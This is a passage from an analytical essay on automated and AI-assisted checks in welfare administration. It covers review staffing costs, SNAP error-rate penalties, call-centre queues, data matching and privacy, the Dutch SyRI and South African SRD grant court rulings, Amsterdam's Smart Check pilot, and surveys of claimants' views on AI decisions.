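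An unfair flag does more harm in a Targeted Case Review than in a check on an advance, where the claimant waits a day. In a review, she has to gather bank statements, give an interview and meet a deadline, and she can lose her whole payment if she doesn't. Dame Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, said DWP would consider alternatives if the model does not perform as expected. Finding errors at a higher rate would be a reasonable test of performance, but DWP would also need to count the entitled people whose payments stopped because they did not reply in time. HMRC did not record how long its wrongful suspensions lasted, so it could not say how much they had harmed the parents.

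## Simulations of what human review costs and saves

Agencies ration human review because it takes staff time. An agency can estimate that time by multiplying the number of flags by the minutes each one takes. The 6,500 flags in the worked example take about 540 hours at five minutes each, or 1,080 at ten. If that many flags arrive every month and each reviewer has 1,600 hours a year for the work, the agency needs about four reviewers at five minutes a flag or eight at ten. Reviewing all 100,000 monthly claims for ten minutes each would take about 125 reviewers.

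At $40 an hour, the extra five minutes per flag costs about $21,700 a month. If the extra time made the careless reviewer perform as well as the careful one, it would prevent 4,361 more wrongful stops, at about $5 each. If the reviewer spent it rereading the same screen, the agency would gain nothing from the expense.

Researchers can use simulations to compare such arrangements before an agency hires anyone. The results are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them, but simulations can show which assumptions matter most.

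### Risk scores, specific flags, or both

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulates a check that some American states already make on food benefits. After a caseworker has decided a claim, an experienced colleague looks for mistakes before any money goes out. The data come from government audits of randomly chosen cases, in which auditors interview the household again and record each error and its cause. Chohlas-Wood could therefore calculate how many of these errors different kinds of review would correct:

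- Risk scores: a model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error. Reviewers start at the top and search chosen parts of each case, such as earnings or housing costs. Each part takes ten minutes, and they have a 50% chance of correcting the errors in it.
- AI flags: a language model reads the documents in every case and points to specific discrepancies, such as a payslip that doesn't match the wage the caseworker entered. Each flag takes five minutes to check.
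- Both: reviewers check the flags first, beginning with the riskiest cases, and then search cases that have no flags.

Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, that 80% of its flags are right, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. So if the files contain 100 detectable errors, the AI produces 80 correct flags and 20 false ones. Reviewers spend 500 minutes on these 100 flags and correct 64 errors, or about one every eight minutes.

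In the simulation, 26 states and the District of Columbia start with an error rate of 6% or more, the level at which a new federal charge begins. Combined review brings 26 of the 27 below it, compared with 25 for risk scores and 19 for AI flags alone. Where risk scores and combined review both succeed, risk scores typically cost about seven times as much. The ratio shrinks under other assumptions:

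| Changed assumption | Cost of risk scores alone, as a multiple of combined review |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Checking a flag takes 10 minutes instead of 5 | 4.2 |
| Searching one part of a case takes 5 minutes instead of 10 | 3.5 |
| The model knows exactly which cases contain an error | 3.0 |
| A search succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50% | 2.8 |

Even if a model flagged exactly the cases that contain mistakes, reviewers would still have to find each mistake, so telling them where in the file to look helps more.

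The figure of seven is probably too high, though. Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes per case, while the simulation allows 20 minutes for the same two checks. Faster searches might miss more errors, but the state's timings suggest ordinary review takes less staff time than the main result implies.

The results also depend on the assumption that 80% of flags are right, which Chohlas-Wood does not vary. If only a quarter were right, as in the worked example, reviewers would have to check 320 flags to correct the same 64 errors, at 25 minutes per correction. In the simulation, a false flag only wastes five minutes. But people in the experiments often accepted wrong advice, and if reviewers accepted half of the 20 false flags, they would introduce ten new errors while correcting 64.

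Nobody has yet shown that an AI tool can flag food-benefit errors this well in practice, and a trial of a different tool gives reason for caution. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that drafted follow-up questions for staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. Staff liked the system, and its questions were substantially better than those in old case files. But staff who worked without it in the same trial did equally good work, just as quickly. A comparison with the old files alone would have wrongly attributed the improvement to the tool.

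### Errors that leave no trace in the file

A document check can find a mistyped wage, a miscalculation or a rule the caseworker misapplied, but it can't find income from a job the household never mentioned unless something else in the file suggests it. Chohlas-Wood also assumes that AI will miss information that a claimant deliberately withheld or falsified, as well as false information from a third party.

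The cleaner's false wage belongs in the last group. Her documents all agree, so the AI has nothing to flag, but a reviewer who asked her could still find the error.

These limits affect some states much more than others. In California, AI flags alone quickly bring the error rate below 6%, with about a tenth of the staff time that risk scores need. In Massachusetts, reviewers run out of flags while the rate is still above 6%, and only a wider search brings it down. When Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI can also detect unreported and false information, flags alone are enough in all 27 places. To do that, the AI would need information from outside the claimant's file.

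### What the payment error rate leaves out

States are interested in these checks because of a 2025 federal law, H.R. 1. The federal government has historically paid the whole cost of food benefits. From October 2027, a state will have to pay 5% of that cost if its payment error rate is at least 6%, 10% if the rate is at least 8%, and 15% if it is at least 10%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of States* (2026). A Senate bill would postpone the start by a year. H.R. 1 also cut the federal share of administrative costs from 50% to 25% in October 2026, so a state now pays $30 instead of $20 for an hour of review that costs $40.

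The error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026) reports a national rate of 10.62% for the 2025 financial year, mostly overpayments. Bergh and Rosenbaum work for a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the charge.

The rate leaves out people the state wrongly refused or cut off. Suppose a state pays $1 billion in benefits, of which $100 million is overpayment. Its rate is 10%, so it faces a charge of $150 million. It then demands so much paperwork that households receiving $150 million drop out, of which $55 million was overpayment. The state now overpays $45 million out of $850 million, a rate of 5.3%, and owes nothing. But households have lost $95 million they were entitled to.

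The government does measure wrongful refusals separately. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that states made some error in 44.5% of the cases where they refused, ended or suspended benefits in 2023. That figure includes late letters and unclear notices; the decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, treats figures like the 44.5% as the share of people wrongly refused, and Magesh and colleagues cite a similar one in the same way.

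Even the 17% leaves out applicants who couldn't reach a caseworker for the required interview. FRAC points out that the state records their refusal as proper because they didn't complete the interview. States once received bonuses for performing well on access as well as accuracy, but Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018.

Arizona is the clearest sign that the pressure is increasing wrongful refusals. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that the number of people receiving food benefits there fell by more than half in the ten months after the law passed. For a time, the state apparently refused applicants who couldn't prove who lived with them, even when it had no reason to doubt them. Some of these people were no longer eligible, because the law also tightened the eligibility rules. But those rules changed nationwide, and Arizona cut a much higher percentage of recipients than any other state, according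 to KJZZ's *DES projects Arizona won’t avoid federal penalties caused by SNAP changes* (2026). The state still expects an error rate of 8% next year, which would cost it nearly $150 million.

Supporters of the charge can point to state efforts to improve accuracy. *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* (Boccia and Turman, 2026) describes a team of 65 posts in Indiana that checks cases before payment, and reports that preliminary error rates are falling in 38 states. States could be making better decisions, or they could be turning away people whose cases are hard to get right. Distinguishing the two would require data on each state's wrongful refusals for the same months.

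The law also has an odd exception for very high error rates. Florida's rate of 12.97% in 2025 would cost it around $900 million a year. Its preliminary rate for 2026 has since risen to 14.61%, according to WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026). If the final figure stays above 13.33%, the state will pay nothing until October 2029. The preliminary figures run only to May, and Florida did not sign its contract for AI review until September, so they don't reflect that review. WLRN nevertheless suggests that the state's effort to reduce errors, which includes $4 million for AI review, has backfired.

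### Losing a benefit on hold

Human involvement can stop people from getting benefits if they have to wait too long for it. In Missouri, applicants for food benefits had to telephone for an interview, and the lines were so busy that nearly half of all refusals were for not completing the interview. One plaintiff called ten times in three days. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal court ruled that the state had violated applicants' right to fair procedure. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) uses call records from the case to model the queue.

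Standard staffing formulas assume that a caller who hangs up is gone for good, which shortens the queue. People who need food benefits usually call again. In the model of Daw and colleagues, some return within hours and others after several days, while successful applicants come back six months later to renew. When the lines are overloaded, the model reduces to a simple equation:

Applicants lost per day = new applicants − (agents × successful calls per agent × share of those calls left after renewals)

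Suppose 600 people apply each day, and 50 agents each complete 20 successful calls a day. Renewals take up half of these 1,000 calls, leaving 500 for new applicants, so 100 people a day give up for good. The table shows how this number varies with these assumptions.

| Change | Applicants lost per day |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 10% more agents | 50 |
| 10% more calls per agent | 50 |
| Renewals half as often | 0 |
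| Renewals twice as often | 267 |

Bergh and Rosenbaum report that Illinois and Georgia now require most households to renew twice as often. More frequent checks may catch changes in income sooner, but renewals could crowd out new applicants unless these states add staff.

One of the Missouri call centres had 52 agents for about 2,930 calls a day. Daw and colleagues estimate that only about 620 of those calls came from new applicants. Callers who got through had waited almost two hours on average. The centre would need 194 agents to bring the average wait below a minute. The standard formula gives 125, which is more than double the current staff but about a third too few.

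Missouri had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to answer calls within about two minutes. Daw and colleagues calculate that it could reach the same target with no new staff by cutting the time per call by 75%, or with 50 more staff by halving it. A 75% cut would reduce a 22-minute call there to less than six minutes. The model assumes that shorter calls succeed just as often, but a rushed interviewer might well miss something and cause payment errors that other staff then have to find.

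The exact numbers are uncertain because the court records don't show how many callers gave up for good or how many of them were entitled to benefits. Daw and colleagues tried a range of plausible values, and they are more confident about which changes help most than about the size of the effects.

### When review speeds up a correct decision

A quick human check saves time when the reviewer can resolve the case using information the agency already has. For example, HMRC's payroll search cleared people who would otherwise have spent weeks gathering documents. Correcting a mistyped wage before the first payment also spares the claimant an appeal or a debt.

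Review causes delay when the reviewer has to wait for the claimant or the claimant has to wait for a reviewer. In Colorado, establishing the facts of an unemployment claim can take weeks because staff have to question both the worker and the employer. Software that drafts the questions faster does little to shorten the time people take to answer them.

A modest staffing mistake can create a long queue. Suppose the agency in the worked example hires four reviewers, expecting each flag to take five minutes, but each takes ten. The reviewers clear only about half of the 6,500 flags that arrive each month. After three months, about 9,750 cases are waiting, and about 7,350 of them belong to people who are entitled to their money. If the agency withholds payment until review, the delay will have wrongly stopped payment in those 7,350 or so cases.

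Delay may also affect some groups more than others. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show that when an agency serves people strictly in ranked order, relative gaps between groups can grow as resources shrink. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another are in the highest risk band. Both groups face the same check if staff review everyone, but if staff can review only that band, people in the first group are three times as likely to have their payments delayed.

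For existing claimants, the agency can avoid most of this harm by continuing to pay while it checks. New applicants have no payment to continue, so they need a deadline. Federal rules give states 30 days to provide food benefits to eligible households, or seven days in urgent cases, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). A state could pay anyone whose review was unfinished by then and recover the money later if necessary. But any overpayments would raise the state's error rate, which could cost it millions of dollars under the new law, while making an eligible family wait would not raise the rate.

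## Whether more personal data makes decisions more correct

A claimant's file may not include her second job, the partner who has moved in or the savings in another account. To find out, the agency has to ask others, usually her bank, her employer or another public body, and privacy law limits how much it may collect. If it collects too little, it will pay some people who aren't entitled, but collecting everything it can would reveal a great deal about entitled claimants.

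Agencies can stop collecting some kinds of personal data, though not all, without making their decisions less correct, contrary to the usual assumption. Many records that they use to find fraud don't show whether someone is entitled to benefits.

### Facts that settle a claim and facts that raise suspicion

A person with more than £16,000 in savings normally cannot get Universal Credit. Her bank balances on the relevant day nearly settle whether she is over that limit, though some of the money might belong to someone else. Dutch authorities compared claimants' records with water use in 65 municipalities, but no benefit rule mentions water use. Low use could suggest that a claimant lived somewhere else, but someone still had to find out where she lived.

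A record's usefulness depends on how closely it bears on the legal condition, so the same record can settle one condition and only raise suspicion about another. A bank balance shows whether a claimant is over the savings limit, but rapid growth in that balance over a year could come from undeclared earnings or an inheritance. The Dutch government mixed both kinds of evidence when it explained SyRI, a fraud-detection system that the Hague District Court later stopped. The court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) quotes the government's examples. One was a person on social assistance who had assets in an account that the tax administration knew about and the municipality did not. Those assets bear directly on entitlement. Another was a person who had several lock-up garages and registered several vehicles in a short time, which is at most a reason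 to ask questions.

Extra data can also protect claimants. In Britain's Child Benefit checks, payroll records cleared thousands of parents who had come under suspicion because of their travel records. The payroll records helped because they gave evidence of whether the family still lived in the country, which the travel records had not settled.

An accurate record can mislead when an agency uses it for a new purpose. A bank has to record that money arrived in an account, but not whether it was wages, a loan or cash the customer was holding for a neighbour. A tax authority may need only a person's income for the year, while a benefits agency needs to know when she earned it. Correcting errors in the data would not help in either case, because the missing fact was never recorded. Purpose limitation, which restricts the reuse of data, is usually defended as a privacy protection, but it also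 guards against this kind of mistake.

### More sources can mean more mistakes

Suppose the agency in the worked example replaces its software with ten data matches. Each match flags 15% of the 2,000 ineligible claims and 1% of the 98,000 eligible ones. For simplicity, assume the matches are independent, so a claim wrongly flagged by one is no more likely to be wrongly flagged by another. The results depend heavily on how many matches must flag a claim before the agency acts.

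| Rule for flagging a claim | Ineligible claims flagged | Eligible claims flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One match in use | 300 | 980 | 77% |
| Ten in use, any one is enough | 1,606 | 9,371 | 85% |
| Ten in use, at least two must agree | 911 | 418 | 31% |

With ten matches and no further condition, the agency catches about as many ineligible claims as the original software did but flags nearly twice as many entitled people, because each new source adds another chance of wrongly flagging an honest claimant. Requiring two matches to agree removes almost all of the wrong flags, but the agency then misses more than half of the ineligible claims.

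Real matches would do worse than the last row, since one mistake, such as the cleaner's false wage, often turns up in several databases.

The agency searches ten sets of records about all 100,000 people whether it requires one match or two. Changing this requirement can therefore make its decisions much more or much less correct without changing how much it intrudes on claimants' privacy.

### What careful review costs in privacy

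The careful reviewer in the worked example prevents 4,410 of the 4,900 possible wrongful stops. To do so, he has to look into the affairs of 4,900 people who were entitled to their money, and he learns much more about them than the careless reviewer does.

The amount of personal data the careful reviewer sees depends on what he asks for. If one payslip settles each case, he reads 4,900 payslips from entitled people. If he instead asks each of them for three months of bank statements, and they make 60 transactions a month, he receives 882,000 transactions, hardly any of which help show whether an employer paid the disputed wage. The transactions can show which clinic a claimant attends, whether she gives to a church, and who lends her money when she runs short. They also include the names of friends and relatives who never claimed anything.

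A review that clears a wrongly flagged claimant still intrudes on her privacy. A cleaner may keep her benefit, for example, but an official has read about her debts. The review protects her only from a risk that the agency's software created by flagging her. Where designers can prevent wrong flags, they spare claimants both the risk and the review.

### A person reading and software scanning

The software in the example reads 100,000 claims and the reviewer reads 6,500. It is not obvious which of them intrudes more.

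The American judge Richard Posner argued in 2005, in defence of electronic surveillance by intelligence agencies, that a computer cannot invade anyone's privacy because it isn't conscious. A benefits agency could make the same argument about software that checks claimants' records. Software doesn't gossip about claimants, feel contempt for them or recognise them at the school gate, as an official in a small town might. If it scans a record, finds nothing and deletes its copy, no one has learned anything. Huq's worry that every extra reviewer is another person who reads the file fits this view.

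People value privacy partly because information gives others power over them, and software can use information without understanding it. A scan of a claimant's bank account can lead to a suspended payment, a home visit or a place on a list that other agencies consult. Software can also search everyone's data, which caseworkers would not have time to do. Claimants may change their behaviour if they know the agency scans their accounts, for example by refusing help from a relative because the deposit might look like income. The Hague court similarly thought that people would be less willing to give the government information if they did not trust it to protect their privacy.

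A human reviewer also has the advantage of being able to stop reading after finding the right payslip, while a typical software scan processes every field it can access.

These arguments are about two different harms. Having another person see your records is embarrassing, even if nothing follows from it. Being searched by a powerful organisation is dangerous, whether or not anyone reads the results. A fixed query that looks for one fact and keeps nothing about most people seems milder than an official reading a full set of bank statements. An automated search that combines a dozen databases and leaves behind a secret risk rating seems much worse than a short phone call. An agency therefore can't claim to respect privacy based only on whether a person looked at the data.

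### How SyRI worked

SyRI was designed with some of these concerns in mind. Municipalities, benefits agencies, the tax administration, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could form an alliance and ask the social affairs minister to run a project. A separate agency then combined their files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. Software compared the coded records with a risk model. According to the government, the model gave points for each indicator, more for rarer ones, and produced a potential hit when the total passed a threshold.

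The agency restored the names of people with an increased risk only after this step. Analysts at the labour inspectorate checked these cases, partly to remove mistaken hits, and decided which ones deserved investigation. The minister sent a "risk report" on each of those to the bodies involved. The agency had to delete its project files within four weeks of passing on the flagged cases. The inspectorate had four weeks to delete the data of anyone it had checked and cleared. Risk reports could stay on a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for them.

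The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, fines and permits. For health insurance, the system could use only whether a person was insured. The list was closed, but The Hague District Court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not fit into it.

The authorities did not tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that they were the subject of a risk report. They only had to announce each project in the official gazette. People who suspected they were on the register could ask whether they were.

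### Why the court stopped SyRI

Several civil society groups sued, and a trade union federation joined them. The court decided the case in February 2020 under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Interference with this right by a state must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society. To be necessary, it must meet a pressing social need, be proportionate to its aim and be the least intrusive reasonable way to achieve that aim.

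The court accepted much of the government's case. It agreed that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim, that the state should use new technology to do it, and that there was a pressing social need, citing undisputed estimates of €153 million a year or more in fraud. The groups objected that SyRI's projects had not produced results, but the court held that the state did not have to prove beforehand that the system worked. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from the Netherlands on digital welfare states and human rights* calls the court's acceptance of a pressing need "somewhat disappointing". The court's reasoning is incomplete here, because it is hard to judge whether an intrusion is proportionate without knowing how much fraud it uncovers.

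The court found that SyRI's aim did not justify its intrusion on privacy, mainly because the system was so secret. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people might adjust their behaviour. It told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree and no machine learning, but the court could not check this. People named in a risk report could not easily defend themselves against it, and people who were not named could not find out whether the state had handled their data properly.

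The secrecy also made it impossible to tell whether SyRI discriminated. The authorities had used it only in what they called problem neighbourhoods. The court did not think this was always wrong, but it saw a risk that the system would link people to fraud because they were poor or had an immigrant background.

The government pointed out that people checked the cases the software flagged. The court considered this insufficient, because outsiders could not see how the analysts made the final selection and the people selected were not told. An agency that relies on human review to justify an intrusive system would therefore be wise to let outsiders see how the review works. The court did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22, although it found that the report had a significant effect on a person's private life.

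The other main weakness was that nobody independent had considered the data as a whole. Each body judged whether its own records were necessary for a project, but no one had to judge whether the combined set was excessive. A steering group gave advice, but its members were bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and the minister could ignore the advice.

The ruling was narrow, because the court left in place the general law that lets these bodies exchange data. It also distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which Dutch judges had allowed agencies to match a limited set of records on objective criteria. The court did not order the government to disclose the models or destroy the data it had collected. According to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al v Netherlands*, the government announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal. A government that published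 its model but carried on collecting data would be taking a legal risk, because the court considered the secrecy and the amount of data together and never said that openness alone would have made SyRI lawful.

Secrecy can make some fraud indicators harder to evade. If people know that a fraud model counts lock-up garages, they can rent one in a cousin's name. But publishing a savings limit doesn't help anyone evade it, because the limit is already in the law. Agencies mostly need secrecy for indicators that only raise suspicion, which are also the ones most likely to be wrong about an honest person. Some courts have rejected claims of commercial secrecy. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes how a journalist sought the code of a system that makes welfare decisions in the Swedish town of Trelleborg. The town said the code was a trade secret, but the court ruled that it was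 a public document.

### South Africa's bank and database checks

The Hague court did not have to decide whether SyRI's results were correct. A South African court, by contrast, had to consider a system that plainly made mistakes, in a case that was not about the system's intrusion on privacy.

South Africa created the Social Relief of Distress grant during the pandemic for adults with little or no income. It now pays R370 a month, about $23, and applicants qualify only if their income is no more than R624 a month. Software compares each application with government databases, such as tax, student aid and unemployment insurance records, and checks how much money reached the applicant's bank account that month. If the databases and the bank check disagree, the bank check overrides the databases.

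Suppose a woman with no income borrows R700 for a funeral. The software counts the loan as income, which puts her over the limit for the grant in the month when she is most short of money. Campaigners who took the government to court said the checks also double-counted transfers within a household, recorded income that applicants had never received, and ignored monthly changes in income.

Twala (2025) ruled for the campaigners in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The judge held that "income" means money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means other regular payments the person has a legal right to. A loan, an occasional gift or a neighbour's money counts as neither. The bank check was therefore measuring the wrong thing, however accurate it was.

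The database checks were unreliable because people stayed on the lists after their circumstances had changed. The government suggested that applicants should keep their entries up to date, which Twala called absurd because the databases belong to the government. The campaigners cited a 2021 report that linked old unemployment data and frequent job changes to a false rejection rate of 35%, or about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. This figure is an estimate, but the government did not offer a better one.

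The judgment rests on the constitutional rights to equality and social security. Judge Twala found the checks irrational and unfair because they excluded people the grant was meant for, and concluded that the government was using them to save money. The applicants' privacy played almost no part in the judgment. Twala upheld two rather intrusive questions on the application form, about how a person usually obtains her basic necessities and how much money she received last month, including gifts. He thought the government could legitimately ask about everything as long as it counted only what the law treats as income or support.

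This distinction between asking and checking makes sense for correctness, because a person can explain that R700 was a loan, which a bank balance doesn't show. But the rules also barred her from giving new evidence on appeal, so she might never have had the chance to explain. The government conceded that this had to change, and the judge struck the rule out.

The Treasury's best argument was that it had no other equally reliable way to check the means of millions of people. Without the bank check, it said, the grant would in effect go to everyone who applied. That claim seems exaggerated, since the agency could use the check to decide whom to question. The campaigners had proposed a compromise in which the agency would ignore the bank results until it had satisfied the court that it had fixed the faults. Twala declared both kinds of check invalid and left it to the government to find a replacement.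 Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, stresses that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves, but governments have to monitor them.

The government has appealed the ruling, so it may not stand. The Treasury complained that the judge had treated the grant as a general programme against poverty, according to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*. At the hearing in August 2026, the state said that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports. That figure covers the whole judgment, which also required the government to plan for a larger grant and a higher income limit, so it does not show what dropping the checks alone would cost. The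 appeal judges had not ruled by 25 November, according to Damons (2026) in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*.

Neither court's approach would have been enough in the other's case. Even if South Africa published every detail of its bank check and limited it to one figure per person, it would still refuse the woman who borrowed money for a funeral. The Dutch state would still have combined the records of whole neighbourhoods without telling the residents, even if SyRI had never flagged an innocent person.

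### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

After the childcare benefits scandal, Amsterdam set out to build a model that would select social assistance applications for closer investigation while using little data and treating groups equally. The city let reporters from MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw examine the model and its results, so their investigation, published in June 2025, gives an unusually full account.

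The model, called Smart Check, used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, whether they had received benefits before and how many addresses they had on file. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided postcodes because these can stand in for ethnicity. They also chose a type of model that shows how much each fact adds to a score, so a caseworker could see why it had flagged someone.

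The designers trained the model on past investigations, and the first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. Leaving out nationality had not prevented this, because other facts carried similar information and the past investigations may have been uneven. The team then gave some training cases more weight, and the difference largely disappeared in tests.

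In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also sent more people for investigation than the city had hoped, and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly €500,000.

The pilot was small, so the figures for particular groups may be partly due to chance. It also involved only one model, and a better one might exist. Still, the result suggests that deleting sensitive fields does not make a model fair. The city also needed data on nationality and gender to detect the bias.

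Abandoning the model didn't make the old process fair, because caseworkers still decided whom to investigate and they have biases of their own. Still, people at the city learned from a short trial and chose to give up a system the city had paid for, which protected claimants before the model became routine.

### Wolff on the humiliation of proving need

An agency could collect only relevant facts, keep them secure and reach the right decision, and still treat people badly. Jonathan Wolff, a British political philosopher, argued this in *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos* (1998).

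Wolff starts from the widely held view that a fair society should support people who cannot earn a living, but need not support those who could and choose not to. Officials have to question claimants to tell the two groups apart. To get benefits when jobs are plentiful, an unemployed man has to show that he has tried to find work and that nobody wants to employ him. He must admit this to himself and then convince a stranger of it. Wolff calls this "shameful revelation", and it lowers the man's opinion of himself even though he gets the money he is owed.

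Wolff also objects to the suspicion involved. A person who has to prove every statement learns that the state does not take her word, while better-off people seldom have to account for themselves. He argues that because egalitarians care about respect as well as fair shares, they may sometimes have to accept a less precise distribution to avoid degrading people. South Africa's question about how an applicant usually obtains her basic necessities illustrates his concern, since answering honestly might mean admitting that she depends on her sister for food.

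One reply is that imprecise decisions also harm people. If an agency stops asking about disability and pays everyone the same, people with high extra costs get less than they need. Another is that the shame depends on what the agency asks. Pensioners prove their age without embarrassment because being 67 is not a failing. An agency can often ask about a circumstance, such as last month's wages, without making people confess to inadequacy.

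Data matching can spare people from having to plead for help when it finds poor households from existing records and they are helped without an application, as Catalonia's energy system partly does. Wolff's complaint about suspicion would still apply if the agency secretly searched the same records for fraud. Though his argument doesn't rule out means-testing, it gives agencies a reason to ask no more than the law requires, even when the claimant would consent and the answer might be useful.

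### Ways to decide correctly with less data

The simplest remedy is to ask the claimant before looking elsewhere. Suppose the agency shows each of the 6,500 flagged people the figure in dispute and invites a reply, and 80% of the 4,900 who are entitled settle the matter with a single document. The reviewer then needs to look further into only 980 entitled people. For the other 3,920, the reviewer learns only one fact, and the claimant knows what it is.

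Asking the claimant has drawbacks. Some people will miss the message, so the reviewer should try again to reach them before any payment stops. The question also warns dishonest claimants, and a few will send forged payslips. The reviewer can catch most forgeries by confirming the payslip with the employer, which is still a narrower inquiry than collecting three months of bank statements. Wolff's argument suggests that the wording matters too, since "Did you receive this wage?" is easier to answer without humiliation than "How do you support yourself?"

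The agency could use a narrower query, asking a bank only whether a claimant's savings exceeded the limit on a certain day and receiving a yes or no. It would learn nothing about her shopping or about why the money was there, and the account might be one she manages for her mother. The less a query reveals, the harder it is to spot a mistake in the answer. A narrow query is therefore safest when a "no" ends the check and a "yes" leads the agency to ask the claimant about the money. South Africa's system used the bank's figure to refuse claims without asking first.

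Deleting data early limits what an agency can do with it later and reduces the harm from a leak. SyRI's rule that officials should destroy the data of cleared people within weeks was a good one. But early deletion can also destroy evidence of an agency's mistakes. Redress for the Dutch childcare scandal, for example, depended on old files. An agency can reduce this conflict by keeping different records for different lengths of time. It could delete the bank statements of people it has cleared, keep the documents behind an adverse decision until the appeal deadline has passed, and store a short note of each check with its date, reason and result. These notes would let auditors count wrong flags without rereading people's finances, but they should not count against claimants in later reviews.

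A named person outside the fraud team should have to approve each database before the agency searches it. None of these measures covers that choice, which affects everyone who claims. The approver would ask which legal condition the data bear on, how an honest and entitled person might trigger a match, and whether a less intrusive source would do. The SyRI case shows that someone also has to consider the sources in combination. The approval must also cover what staff will do with a match, because a travel record that is fairly harmless when it leads to a letter can do harm when staff use it to stop a payment.

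Approvers may come to rubber-stamp requests just as reviewers do, particularly if their only evidence is the fraud team's own forecast. They could first ask for a small trial, in which the agency runs the new match on a sample, contacts 200 of the people it flags without touching their payments, and counts how many have an innocent explanation. If 150 of them do, the approver can refuse the source, or allow it only as a reason to ask people for an explanation. The permission should expire after a year or two, so that someone has to review the results before the agency can keep using the data.

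## What claimants and caseworkers say

Anyone approving a new database needs some idea of what claimants would tolerate. Wolff's worry about humiliation is also a claim about how claimants feel, which they can confirm or dispute. Researchers have asked claimants and caseworkers about automated decisions. Their answers are good evidence of what people want and of work that agencies don't record, but how a person feels about a decision doesn't show whether it was correct.

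### Faster decisions and more wrongful refusals

Software may decide claims sooner than officials do, but wrongly refuse more people. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people how they would weigh one against the other. They ran three studies:

| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 | US, December 2024 |
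|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| Wait if officials decide | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 40 working days |
| Time the AI saves | 1–6 weeks | 0–3 weeks | 0–50% |
| Extra wrongful refusals by the AI | 5–30% | 0–20% | 0–50% |
| Questions per person | 36 trade-offs | 20 trade-offs | 30 pairs of AI systems |

In the first two studies, participants used a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI) to say who should handle a claim. In the third, they chose between two AI systems. About half the participants in each study gave their own view, and the rest answered as they thought someone in the other group would.

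On average, saving a week made up for 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals in the first US study and 5 points in the UK study. A week was an eighth of the wait in the US study but a quarter in the UK one, so the higher UK figure doesn't necessarily mean the British are more tolerant of wrongful refusals. In all three studies, cutting the wait by a tenth made up for about two points more wrongful refusals.

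That rate doesn't mean people would accept the AI on those terms. When British participants read that the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as officials, their average answer was 45.4, slightly in favour of the officials.

The rate also depends on how people read the question. If officials wrongly refuse 10% of entitled applicants, "5% more" could mean 15% or 10.5%. Among 98,000 entitled people, that is 4,900 more wrongful refusals on the first reading and 490 on the second. Dong and colleagues treat the figures as percentage points, but some participants may have read them differently, so an agency would be unwise to use the rate as a target.

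Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points in the US and 5.7 in the UK. This gap is small compared with the differences between individuals. In the UK, answers to the question about equal performance had a standard deviation of 28.7, so many claimants must have been more willing to let the AI decide than the typical non-claimant was. But claimants were less willing on average in all 56 trade-offs.

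In the third study, claimants gave errors about 9% less weight than non-claimants did, and gave speed about half as much weight. This is surprising, since claimants are the people who may be wrongly refused or have to wait for the money. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants care about something the questions left out, but the study can't show what.

The researchers also told some of the British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. Those participants believed this, but it made no significant difference to their preferences. Britain has since moved towards letting software decide first and offering a person afterwards. This result gives little reason to think the offer will make claimants more comfortable with software making the first decision.

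### Why a survey of the general public can mislead

In the first US study, one participant in five was a claimant, about the same share as in the population. The average answer of such a sample is about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants'. An agency that consulted the public in the usual way would mostly learn what non-claimants want for claimants.

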